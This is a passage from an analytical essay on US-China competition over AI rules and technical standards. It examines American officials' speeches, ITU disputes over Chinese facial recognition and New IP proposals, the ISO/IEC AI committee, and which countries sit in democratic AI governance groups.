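The plan's remedy is to compete for influence over rules within these bodies rather than leave them. It instructs the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in them to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence." China also has a seat in several of these bodies. The plan fully supports the ambition claim but only partly supports the exclusion claim, since opposing a country's proposals is different from excluding it from the discussions.

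In *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that opposition to Chinese influence recurs throughout the US AI Action Plan. It also finds that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market that China will supply if the United States does not. The plan leaves room to work with allies on export controls but, in the think tank's assessment, does not call for global collaboration on AI safety or security.

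The White House does warn of catastrophic risks in the plan. It says the most powerful systems may soon help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a given answer.

### The danger of surveillance norms

Officials who want democracies to write the rules argue that if governments that monitor and censor their citizens set the norms for AI, those practices will spread. This defence does not depend on market share. Sullivan and Vestager made it in 2021, and the Action Plan's complaint about facial recognition is a narrower version.

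Andrew Imbrie and Ryan Fedasiuk set out the case at length in a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They cite a 2019 estimate by the Oxford researcher Valentin Weber that more than 100 countries buy surveillance and censorship equipment from China and Russia, take training in it or imitate the two countries' methods. The estimate counts imitation as well as purchases and training, combines China with Russia and covers much besides AI, so it does not show how many countries adopted a rule that Beijing wrote.

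Other evidence supports the worry. In October 2019 the US government put four Chinese AI companies, iFlyTek, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu, on a trade blacklist for their roles in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. China's own safety tests for language models already include political requirements, so officials have reason to fear that these might become an international model. This evidence does not show whether Chinese proposals in standards committees have had that effect.

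Still, the defence of liberal values justifies less than the officials claim. It is a reason to oppose particular standards for surveillance or censorship, but not for one country to dominate standards on cybersecurity or on how AI agents identify themselves, where privacy and free speech may hardly come up. Imbrie and Fedasiuk also combine this defence with a plan to hold China back. They want allies to shape global norms for AI and to coordinate export controls that would help keep China dependent on imported AI chips. A Chinese reader could fairly cite their report for both the ambition claim and the denial claim, although it comes from a think tank rather than a government.

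American officials have also put political content into their own guidance. The Action Plan told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk. It wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", and it ordered tests of Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. These measures make it harder to present American standards as neutral and Chinese ones as political, although none of them resembles the Chinese regulator's power to stop a model from launching.

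### Rejecting global governance

Since 2025 American officials have also argued that nobody should write global rules for AI. Their most frequent spokesman is Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In August 2025 he spoke in Incheon, South Korea, to ministers of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes China. His prepared text, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025), set national sovereignty against "global governance and technocratic control." He offered the ministers a choice between the European model of "fear and overregulation" and a deal for American technology.

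The next month he took the argument to the UN Security Council. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account, dates the speech to 24 September 2025 and reads it to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy. He rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and said he wanted to make American AI the global benchmark.

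In Trump's first term, Kratsios argued for AI principles among like-minded democracies. But in February 2026, he told delegates at the AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued in the same speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), that AI governance must be local and that obsessions with risk become "excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization." He added that a focus on speculative risks entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

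Liang's Beijing Review article on the Bletchley summit had made nearly the same argument. Kratsios and Liang differ on whom they blame, but both suspect that talk of AI safety protects people who already have power.

Other officials leave more room for cooperation. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told the Atlantic Council in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance." But he also described possible benefits of working with other countries against cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not decided how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Later that month, he presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit and urged governments to stop seeing AI mainly through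 "the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

Trump took the same position in China. At the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of what his administration now calls super intelligence. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold America back in its race with China. He also told the leaders that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control at the same talks.

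### Writing rules and refusing them

At a meeting of G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, the American hosts refused to accept global rules for AI but wanted other governments to follow American ones. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Kratsios presenting the "Carolina Principles", under which governments would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations." A White House official added that Washington would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI.

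As the meeting opened, Stan argued in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) that Washington was trying to stop others from creating bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred. But the next day every G20 member, including China, endorsed the American text. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) summarises it as a call for governments to regulate sector by sector and avoid new regulatory bodies for AI. Although the text is not binding and mostly recommends restraint, it tells twenty governments how to regulate, so it is itself a rule. Kratsios told reporters that the principles could apply "within any legal system", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

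The ministers also went beyond restraint, and the accompanying statement has a section on technical standards, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). In New Delhi, Kratsios had announced an American initiative to develop standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. American officials thus object to intergovernmental bodies with authority over AI but are eager to shape the voluntary standards that companies follow.

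They also hope to set standards through the market. In Incheon, Kratsios predicted that the best open models, which anyone can download and modify, "may become industry standard setters", and promised to help their American developers. If foreign hospitals and ministries build on American models, they inherit American design choices without a treaty. But Kratsios told the Delhi summit that the United States wanted to win "on the merits" and to work with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards."

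His denial deserves some weight. A country that can refuse a product has more freedom than one under a binding rule, and Chinese companies compete for the same customers with open models. But a buyer that has built its public services on one supplier's technology can't easily switch. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security told Reuters that Chinese competition had made the administration more anxious to keep the rest of the world "within the American tech ecosystem." Under the Chinese concept of discourse power, using a technological lead to make one country's practices the default everywhere would count as writing the rules.

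The ambition claim still holds after 2025, though the rules in question have changed. The first sign that would count against it, a willingness to accept rules from a body the United States does not lead, has not appeared. The exclusion claim has less support at Chapel Hill, where Chinese representatives sat in the audience and Beijing joined the consensus. Beijing may have agreed because the text was non-binding and committed it to little. Three weeks later, Gold (2026) found in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Washington was almost alone at the United Nations in wanting AI to advance without government ground rules. Evidently, not every country that joined the unanimous vote for the Carolina Principles supported the American position.

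Western governments also no longer share a single position on AI rules. American officials now direct many of their complaints at the European Union, and Canada sent a delegation to Chapel Hill to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety." Raimondo and Vestager called for democratic rules together in 2021, but a Chinese critic who quotes them today is describing a partnership between the United States and the European Union that has since weakened.

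Reuters observed that the American goals largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, which want less regulation or a role in writing it. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) lists the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic among the guests due to appear with Lutnick.

### Reasons and motives

| Speaker or document | Audience | Reasons given for the position on rules | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
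|---|---|---|---|
| Raimondo, Sullivan and Blinken, July 2021 | Technology summit in Washington | Democratic values, privacy, intellectual property, security | None in the quoted remarks |
| Vestager, July 2021 | The same summit | Individual dignity, fear of mass surveillance | None in the quoted remarks |
| Harris, November 2023 | American embassy in London | Order and stability, safety | Cites AI-powered cyberattacks |
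| Commerce Department on CAISI, June 2025 | Public statement | Innovation, national security | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | US agencies and the public | Global market, American values, security | Warns of cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
| Kratsios, August 2025 to February 2026 | APEC, UN Security Council, New Delhi summit | Sovereignty, growth, American exports | Dismisses existential risk as ideology |
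| Helberg, June 2026 | Atlantic Council | Distrust of supranational bodies | Open to coordination on cyber and infrastructure threats |
| Trump, November 2026 | APEC leaders in Shenzhen | Innovation, the race with China | Admits "bad elements" |

The change between administrations is a rough test of the claim that talk of safety was a pretext for American ambition. If the pretext had been essential, officials should have found it hard to drop. Instead, after playing safety down, they stated the ambition more bluntly. This suggests that Washington did not need a pretext, but it does not show that Biden's officials were sincere. They may have feared catastrophe and wanted to lead on rules as a separate matter, or they may have used a pretext that their successors found unnecessary. Both explanations fit equally well.

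Speeches cannot establish a government's real motives, partly because officials choose reasons to suit their listeners. Harris spoke about the dangers of AI to governments gathering for a safety summit, while Kratsios offered sovereignty to countries he hoped would buy American technology. Different parts of a government can also have different aims. In an account the White House called fake news, Curi describes the Commerce Department and Kratsios's office competing for control of AI policy during the Chapel Hill meeting, when important decisions about oversight of the most advanced models had yet to be made.

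Officials who dismiss AI risks in speeches may still take them seriously. In the same week of June 2026 that Helberg expressed his distrust of supranational bodies, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government review their models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release. Compliance is voluntary, but the administration would have had little reason to issue the order if it thought the risks were imaginary.

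## The record in technical standards bodies

Chinese and Western delegates have competed over technical standards for years in committees that record who proposed what. These records show ambition on both sides. They also weaken the claim that China is excluded, because Chinese companies and officials have seats on the main committees and win some of what they ask for.

### How a proposal becomes a standard

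The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, began in 1865 by coordinating telegraph signals. Companies, universities and technical groups take part in its standards work alongside governments. A member that wants a new standard sends a written proposal to one of the ITU's study groups. If the group takes up the proposal, it names editors, often from the organisations that submitted it, and they draft the text over several meetings.

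Most drafts then go through a fast route called the alternative approval process. The study group consents to the text, members have four weeks to comment, and if nobody raises a serious problem, the text becomes an ITU Recommendation. Comments can lead to revision, a second review and a return to the study group. Most texts that get this far are approved. In one batch of 34, members approved 32, according to an ITU announcement. Texts with policy or regulatory consequences take a slower route, the traditional approval process, in which the ITU formally consults governments and one government's objection at the final meeting can block approval.

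The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. A private nonprofit, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), represents the United States, and a state agency represents China. Companies don't vote, but their employees draft the texts as experts in working groups. Each national body that joins a committee as a participating member has one vote. *Extraction Of Technical Information From Normative Documents Using Automated Methods* (2018) explains that a new technical committee needs the support of two-thirds of the national bodies voting, and at least five of them must promise to work actively on it. A finished standard needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it.

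Both organisations aim for consensus, which in ISO means that no important interest keeps opposing a standard on a substantial issue. It does not require unanimity. Under these rules, a country with few allies will struggle to get a standard approved, but a determined group of countries can delay one.

A voluntary ITU or ISO standard gains force when governments and buyers use it. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a country that departs from one may have to defend its choice. Public buyers write standards into tenders. In Europe, a separate standards committee is preparing texts that will help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the ISO/IEC committee on AI has set up a group to cooperate with the European one. Governments without the staff to write their own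 specifications may adopt an ITU text as policy.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

In September 2017 the state-owned carrier China Telecom proposed that the ITU's multimedia group, Study Group 16, write requirements for face recognition systems (ITU, *New*, 2017). By June 2018 China Telecom was writing clauses with the equipment maker ZTE, a Beijing university and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ITU, *F.FRAVSReqs*, 2018).

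The work attracted little notice until leaked documents reached the press in late 2019. The Financial Times article *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* describes ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online, told the newspaper that African states tended to go along with such proposals because they lacked the resources to develop their own standards.

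Critics had two complaints, one about human rights and one about commercial advantage. According to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, the face recognition draft required a database to store features such as race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. On the commercial side, a source close to the ITU said that the design of a ZTE street light closely matched the standard that the Chinese group had proposed for smart street lights. For any kind of product, a company that gets its own design into a standard saves itself engineering work and leaves its competitors to catch up.

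The human rights complaint was more serious because the Chinese authorities had sent more than a million Uyghurs to camps in Xinjiang, where companies had also developed systems to identify people's race from their faces. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) predicts that China would present an ITU standard as a UN seal of approval for its use of such products. It also points out that a technical standard normally covers how to encode a music file, not which music people may encode. A draft that calls for every buyer to record skin colour already goes beyond such technical matters, which weakens the argument that a standards committee is a poor place to argue about repression.

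The draft was due to take the fast route, but ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), the project's official log, shows that the study group switched it to the slower, government-led process in March 2020 and confirmed the change that June. In April 2021, ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021), a filing by 19 European states and the European Union, proposed discontinuing the work. Britain listed its concerns and asked for deletion in a separate filing that month, also called ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021). The group agreed to stop the work the same month.

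A Chinese critic could fairly ask why the procedure changed when a Chinese draft was close to approval. Only ITU members can read the filings, so the arguments behind them are not public. But the draft's content is a good enough explanation, because the slower process is meant for texts with regulatory consequences, and a requirement to store racial data has such consequences. The United States did not sponsor either filing, so the episode is weak evidence about Washington's intentions.

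The study group did not oppose Chinese surveillance work in general either. At the same April meeting, according to ITU (2021), it consented to 24 texts, including requirements for edge computing in video surveillance and a test specification for surveillance networks. It also opened a new project on security requirements for video surveillance, which China Telecom and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications had proposed earlier that month in ITU's *New* (2021).

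The two editors of the abandoned draft also edit a similar ITU project, *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018). The ITU still lists it as under study for 2025 to 2028, on the fast route.

In March 2023 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in the United States, published a standard with functional, performance and security requirements for face recognition systems (IEEE, 2023). IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)* lists staff of Alibaba, Huawei and China Telecom among the committee's members. The European governments had stopped one text in another organisation, but this had not kept Chinese companies out of the subject.

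### New IP

Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, made a much bigger proposal in September 2019, when it asked the ITU's standardisation advisory group to begin designing new network protocols. It called them "New IP" after the Internet Protocol, which carries data across today's internet. The Internet Society (2020), a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, lists China Mobile, China Unicom and the Chinese industry ministry as co-proposers. An interview in *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC*, published by NANOG, an association of North American network operators, names a state research academy instead of the ministry.

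Huawei presented New IP as a way to meet needs that an ITU focus group was studying for 2030 and beyond, such as holographic communication and extremely fast responses. Opponents thought the ITU was the wrong place for the work. Marco Hogewoning worked for RIPE NCC, which hands out internet addresses in Europe and neighbouring regions. In *Do We Need a New IP?*, he argues that any evolution of the internet should be left to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group of engineers who maintain its protocols. The Internet Society warned that a new protocol system would probably produce several networks that could not communicate with one another. Some critics also feared the design would give governments finer control over what their citizens did online.

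Both American critics and European telecoms operators opposed the plan. The operators, many of them Huawei's customers, did so through their trade association, ETNO. The Internet Society reports that Huawei modified the proposal in July 2020 and brought it back as "Future Vertical Communications Networks". The ITU did not adopt New IP under either name.

The argument about the right forum was partly self-interested. The Financial Times describes the IETF and two other technical groups as dominated by companies from Europe and North America, while companies from elsewhere tend to drive the work at the ITU. Leaving internet protocols to the IETF therefore keeps them where Western companies are strongest, and a Chinese official could reasonably see this as incumbents protecting their position. But the objection about incompatible networks would hold even if China dominated the IETF, and it seems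 to me the better of the two arguments.

### Elections at the ITU

Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, was secretary-general of the ITU from 2015 to 2022. Both the face recognition draft and New IP failed while he was in office. The post brings prestige, a platform and control of the staff, but the secretary-general has no vote in the study groups and so has no power to pass a standard.

Washington campaigned hard for its candidate to lead the International Telecommunication Union. On 29 September 2022, in Bucharest, the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin beat Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy minister who had also worked for Huawei, by 139 votes to 25, with 172 countries voting. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, so many governments had reasons unrelated to standards to reject a Russian candidate, although many commentators described the election as a choice between an open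 internet and a state-controlled one. China had no candidate, and the ballot was secret.

Bogdan-Martin won a second term as head of the ITU in Doha in November 2026, running unopposed and receiving 164 of 173 votes (Telecompaper, *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*). The other four top posts went to candidates from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia. Fiona Alexander concludes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026) that democratic nations control the ITU's leadership, although Bahrain is an undemocratic monarchy. She has a stake in the subject because she managed the end of the US government's oversight of internet domain names. China won seats on the 48-member council, which controls the budget, and on the 12-member board that settles disputes over radio frequencies and satellites, while Russia won no seat on either.

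The Doha conference also made AI standards for security and interoperability one of the ITU's priorities for the next four years. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 states signed the final documents. Governments had disagreed beforehand about how large a role the agency should have in running the internet, and the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how they had settled the disagreement.

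### The AI committee of ISO and IEC

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its parent committee agreed to create it in 2017 at a meeting in Vladivostok and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs SC 42's secretariat. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018.

Diab did work for Huawei. *Overview & Testbed Update* (Diab, 2017) gave his job as senior director at the company a few months before his appointment. His biography in *OSGi:IIC Joint Workshop* (Diab, 2018), slides for an event in Helsinki, lists both the Huawei job and the committee chair. The Industrial Internet Consortium, an industry group, later described him as a vice president in charge of AI standards strategy at Futurewei, Huawei's American research company. *Looking at the Intersection of AI and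 IIoT* (Chakraborty, 2022) gave him a similar title in May 2022. A biography of one of his colleagues on an IEEE site glosses Futurewei as "Huawei USA". According to ISO, Diab still chairs the committee, and his term runs to the end of 2027.

The United States nominally holds the chair, but Huawei or its subsidiary paid the chairman for at least the first several years. His post therefore does not prove either American or Chinese control. ISO also expects chairs to act neutrally, and a chair cannot pass a standard that the national bodies reject.

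ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) names 15 officers. The United States and Japan have three each, Britain and Ireland have two each, and Canada, China, France, Italy and South Africa have one each. The Chinese officer, Ning Sun, leads the working group on computational approaches, which covers efficient model training, computing devices for machine learning and ways to measure performance. These are commercial subjects, and China also has a natural interest in efficiency because it has trouble buying advanced chips.

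More than 800 experts have taken part in the committee's work. The plan lists 25 observing members and gives the number of participating members as 40 in one place and 45 in another. At least a third of the members are developing countries. The United States and China have one vote each. These rules make it difficult for the United States to achieve the "dominance" of international AI standards that the Commerce Department talks about.

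### American strategy and the Huawei exception

In May 2023 the Biden White House published a national strategy on standards for critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It promised more research money, wider American participation, training for standards experts, and work with allies to defend the integrity of the standards system. It accused strategic competitors of using standards to advance military and autocratic aims. But it kept the traditional American approach of company leadership with government support, and it did not call for removing China from the committees. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan likewise tells officials to counter Chinese influence by arguing inside these bodies.

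In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars companies from supplying American technology to listed firms without a licence. Standards work involves sharing technical details with all participants, and American companies could not be sure that they were allowed to do so when Huawei was present. Some held back, which left Huawei's engineers with less competition in the discussions.

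The department changed the rules in June 2020 so that American companies could share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. In September 2022 it extended the exception to other listed organisations and to some software, and in July 2024 it widened the range of standards activities that qualified.

These changes count against a simple version of the exclusion claim. Washington loosened one of its own controls so that Huawei and American companies could both attend committee meetings, when it could have tried to make committees choose between them. It did so because American officials worried about losing influence if their companies stayed away. The exception did not let Huawei buy chips, so it is not evidence for or against the denial claim.

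### How much influence China has

Beijing's plans show that it wants influence too. In a national outline on standardisation issued in October 2021, the party leadership and the State Council called for China to play a larger part in international standards work. They also set a target of converting more than 85 per cent of international standards into Chinese ones by 2025. This target implies that China expects to follow many rules written by others, at least for now.

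The counts of leadership posts vary widely with the body and the level.

| Posts | Number | Chinese holders |
|---|---|---|
| ITU secretary-general, 2015 to 2022 | 1 | Houlin Zhao |
| People assisting with working-party leadership in ITU Study Group 16, study period from 2017 | 4 | 2, from Huawei and China Telecom |
| SC 42 officers, September 2024 | 15 | 1 |
| Top elected ITU posts, November 2026 | 5 | None |

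China's position is strongest at the lower levels, where members draft the texts. The ITU lists two working-party figures from Chinese companies, and one of them, Yuan Zhang of China Telecom, shares a name with an editor of the face recognition draft. Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei all supported the ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of non-interactive 2D real-person digital human application systems*, a standard for computer-generated presenters approved in March 2022. More texts on "digital humans" followed in 2025, one of which, according to the ITU, covers reliability grades and the quality of rendered heads and hair. Chinese companies are clearly effective at getting such standards approved, though most of these standards do not appear to threaten liberal democracy.

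Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise argued in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023), for the Carnegie Endowment, that fears of a Chinese takeover were exaggerated, because consensus procedures make it hard for any one country to control a committee. The fate of the face recognition draft and New IP supports their argument. Counting proposals can also mislead, because Chinese local governments have paid companies for standards work, which rewarded volume. But Kara Frederick of the Center for a New American Security told Axios that China's rush to entrench its own standards shuts out others. A specification that many poorer countries have built into their infrastructure is hard to replace, even if richer countries ignore it.

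Counting posts and proposals may also miss how the contest is changing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees Beijing moving from exporting infrastructure, and the standards that come with it, towards reshaping the rules and institutions of AI governance, while Washington retreats from setting norms.

### Surveillance, markets and catastrophic risk

The disputes at the ITU were about surveillance, market share and control of the internet's basic protocols, and none of the opponents of the face recognition draft or New IP needed to invoke a catastrophe. The objection to storing racial data does not apply to street lights or animated presenters, and the defence of liberal values in Western speeches has limits too.

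Catastrophic risk is also a small part of SC 42's work. By September 2024 the committee had published 32 standards and had 44 projects under way. Its plan lists new work on many topics, including data labels, system logging, healthcare terms, nudging, human oversight and the reliability of AI systems. The summary of new areas includes nothing on testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or copy itself to another computer. A guide to "red teaming" language models, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, was still under discussion as a possible project.

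The closest match is a 2024 specification on controllability. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) describes it as a basic framework of principles, characteristics and approaches for keeping automated AI systems controllable. It is relevant to loss of human control, but it is general and is not a test that a frontier model could fail. A three-part series on functional safety covers another familiar engineering problem, preventing accidents when AI is part of a machine.

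Most specialists in catastrophic risk work outside SC 42. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) finds that the committee has largely left government AI safety institutes out of its process, and that its members mostly lack the institutes' technical depth. The paper still treats SC 42 as the easiest existing route to globally inclusive standards for frontier AI, partly because nearly every jurisdiction with such an institute already takes part. AI companies have also had some contact with the standards bodies. The programme in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* includes a talk introducing the Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four companies would gain from standards that suit their methods.

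Americans hold this committee's chair and secretariat, yet most of its agenda could have come from any other branch of software engineering. That gives little support to the claim that Western governments are using fear of catastrophe as a pretext to take over AI standards, since this committee would be an obvious place to try it. It also gives little support to the opposite view, that Western governments have put their fears first. A government chiefly worried about losing control of AI would presumably have raised that worry more in a committee where China has a vote.

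## Membership: AI governance groups of democracies

China has a vote in the main standards committees, but it has no seat in most of the smaller groups that the United States, Europe and their partners have used since 2020 to discuss AI. Members usually say the groups are based on shared democratic values, while Chinese critics see the membership lists as proof that China is being excluded. The conditions for joining vary widely.

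| Group | Start | Condition of entry | Could China join? | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | June 2020 | Support for the OECD's AI principles; members' approval | In theory, if members agreed | Responsible development and use of AI | Part of the OECD since July 2024 |
| US-EU Trade and Technology Council | June 2021 | None: a forum for two partners | No | Trade and technology, including AI | Last met under Biden in April 2024 |
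| Quad technology principles | September 2021 | Four fixed authors; any country may support the text | Only as a supporter | Technology in general | Non-binding; principles on standards followed in 2023 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | May 2023 | G7 membership, with a wider Friends Group | Not as a G7 member | Code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Companies have reported through the OECD since 2025 |
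| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2024 | Treaty duties; most outsiders need an invitation | Only once it is in force, with every party's consent | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | 21 signatories and one ratification by mid-2026 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | No formal rules at its launch | No written bar | Testing of advanced AI | Active under a new name, with the same ten members |

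### Shared values as the reason for membership

Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on AI to support research and responsible use. In their joint statement (Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, 2020), the founders tied its work to "human rights, fundamental freedoms, and our shared democratic values" and said they looked forward to working with other interested countries. The United States had held out until weeks before the launch. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's technology chief, told the Associated Press that democracies needed common principles, citing China's use of technology in ways that threaten civil liberties.

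The Trade and Technology Council, which Raimondo had named as a forum for working on AI with allies, linked values to rule-writing more explicitly. In its fact sheet on the council's first meeting, the White House (2021) described 780 million Americans and Europeans who "share democratic values" and announced common principles to "update the rules of the road for a 21st century economy." The *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), released by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), likewise commits both sides to policies based on those values. By April 2024, the two sides wanted "joint leadership" as they worked on rules for AI, quantum technology and 6G, according to a later USTR statement.

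Antony Blinken mentioned China when explaining the council's value. *U.S. and European Union Strengthen Transatlantic Trade Ties*, from the U.S. National Association of Manufacturers, quotes him on the weight of a shared position, "whether that's dealing with China or any other challenge". This supports the claim about Western ambitions. It is weaker evidence about membership, since nobody had proposed adding a third member to the two-member council.

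Leaders of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) were more discreet. In their published principles, they call for technology shaped by "shared democratic values and respect for universal human rights" and "welcome all nations to support" the list (Quad, 2021). The Hindu noted that none of that summit's statements mentioned China, though its presence "loomed large" in many of the results. The G7 leaders also appealed to shared democratic values when they started the Hiroshima Process.

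Members apply the democracy condition loosely. Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, helped found both the Global Partnership and the safety-institute network. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) describes the Hiroshima Process, the OECD and the Global Partnership as forums made up mainly of countries aligned with the United States. That describes the membership better than "democracies" does, and it makes the Chinese complaint about ideological lines harder to dismiss.

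### Absence and exclusion

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. China's UN ambassador had complained of similar behavior to the Security Council three months earlier. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, a China Daily opinion article, the scholars Li and Li (2024) instead write that China has stayed out of recent coalitions because it wants to keep its distance from Western-led norm-setting. Yet they conclude that China "must not be excluded from the critical area of establishing global AI norms."

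The two statements are in tension, because a country that stays out by choice has not been shut out. They can be reconciled, since a government that expects a refusal may choose not to ask and later describe its restraint as principle. But outsiders can't tell from a membership list whether a country expected a refusal or simply wasn't interested.

The membership lists of some groups are almost worthless as evidence. The G7 is decades older than the debate about AI, and the Trade and Technology Council excluded Japan and Canada as well as China. The more useful evidence comes from groups that governments created for AI and that had some freedom to choose their members: the Global Partnership, the Council of Europe convention and the safety-institute network.

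The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Eleven other countries, including the United States, Japan, Argentina and Peru, helped negotiate its AI convention. The Council of Europe (2025) explains that any other country can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if it is invited with the consent of every party. A single party could therefore keep China out indefinitely.

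Beijing would also have to want to join. In the preamble to its AI treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) looks forward to cooperation with other states "that share the same values" and condemns unlawful surveillance and censorship. Parties must take measures to ensure that AI does not undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence. China's leaders openly reject the separation of powers for their country. Such a condition excludes some states in practice, but it follows from the treaty's purpose, much as a disarmament treaty excludes a state that intends to keep its weapons.

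Ten signatories signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 5 September 2024, the day it opened. Li and Li say that 57 countries and regions signed that day and that China was not among them, but 57 is the number of states that negotiated the treaty, counting the Council's members and eleven others. Their account makes the treaty look more like a closed bloc than it is. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories. It records only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026, and gives no date of entry into force.

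The convention has little to do with catastrophic risk, so it does little to support the criticism that Western governments use fear of catastrophe to write rules without China. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use, where many researchers expect loss of control to begin.

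The best counterexample predates all six groups. In June 2019, G20 ministers meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, endorsed a set of non-binding AI principles, and their leaders welcomed them in Osaka later that month. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia all agreed to the text, which asks those who build and run AI systems to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". China was evidently willing to accept that wording, and the United States accepted the principles alongside China despite Beijing's politics.

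The G20 principles are weaker evidence against the exclusion claim than they first appear, though. The G20 took them from a recommendation that the OECD had adopted a month earlier, and China is not an OECD member. Chinese ministers could accept or refuse the wording, but a group of mostly rich democracies had already settled it, which made China a rule taker in the vocabulary of discourse power. The episode shows that Western governments were willing to share principles with China, but not that they were willing to write them together.

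### The network of AI safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes is a harder case because it deals with the very danger that is alleged to be a pretext. When Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, China joined other governments there in supporting an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety.

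The network that followed was narrower. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) was signed by the United States and ten of its allies or close partners. It is attached to a declaration that calls for cooperation on AI partly "to protect and promote democratic values". By the time the network launched in San Francisco that November, Kenya had joined, and Germany and Italy took part only through the European Union. That left ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

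By then, the text no longer mentioned democratic values. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) contains no political condition for membership, and in it the members promise to engage partners "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development". Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for deciding eligibility. The members could therefore have admitted China without rewriting anything, and nobody has published a reason why they did not.

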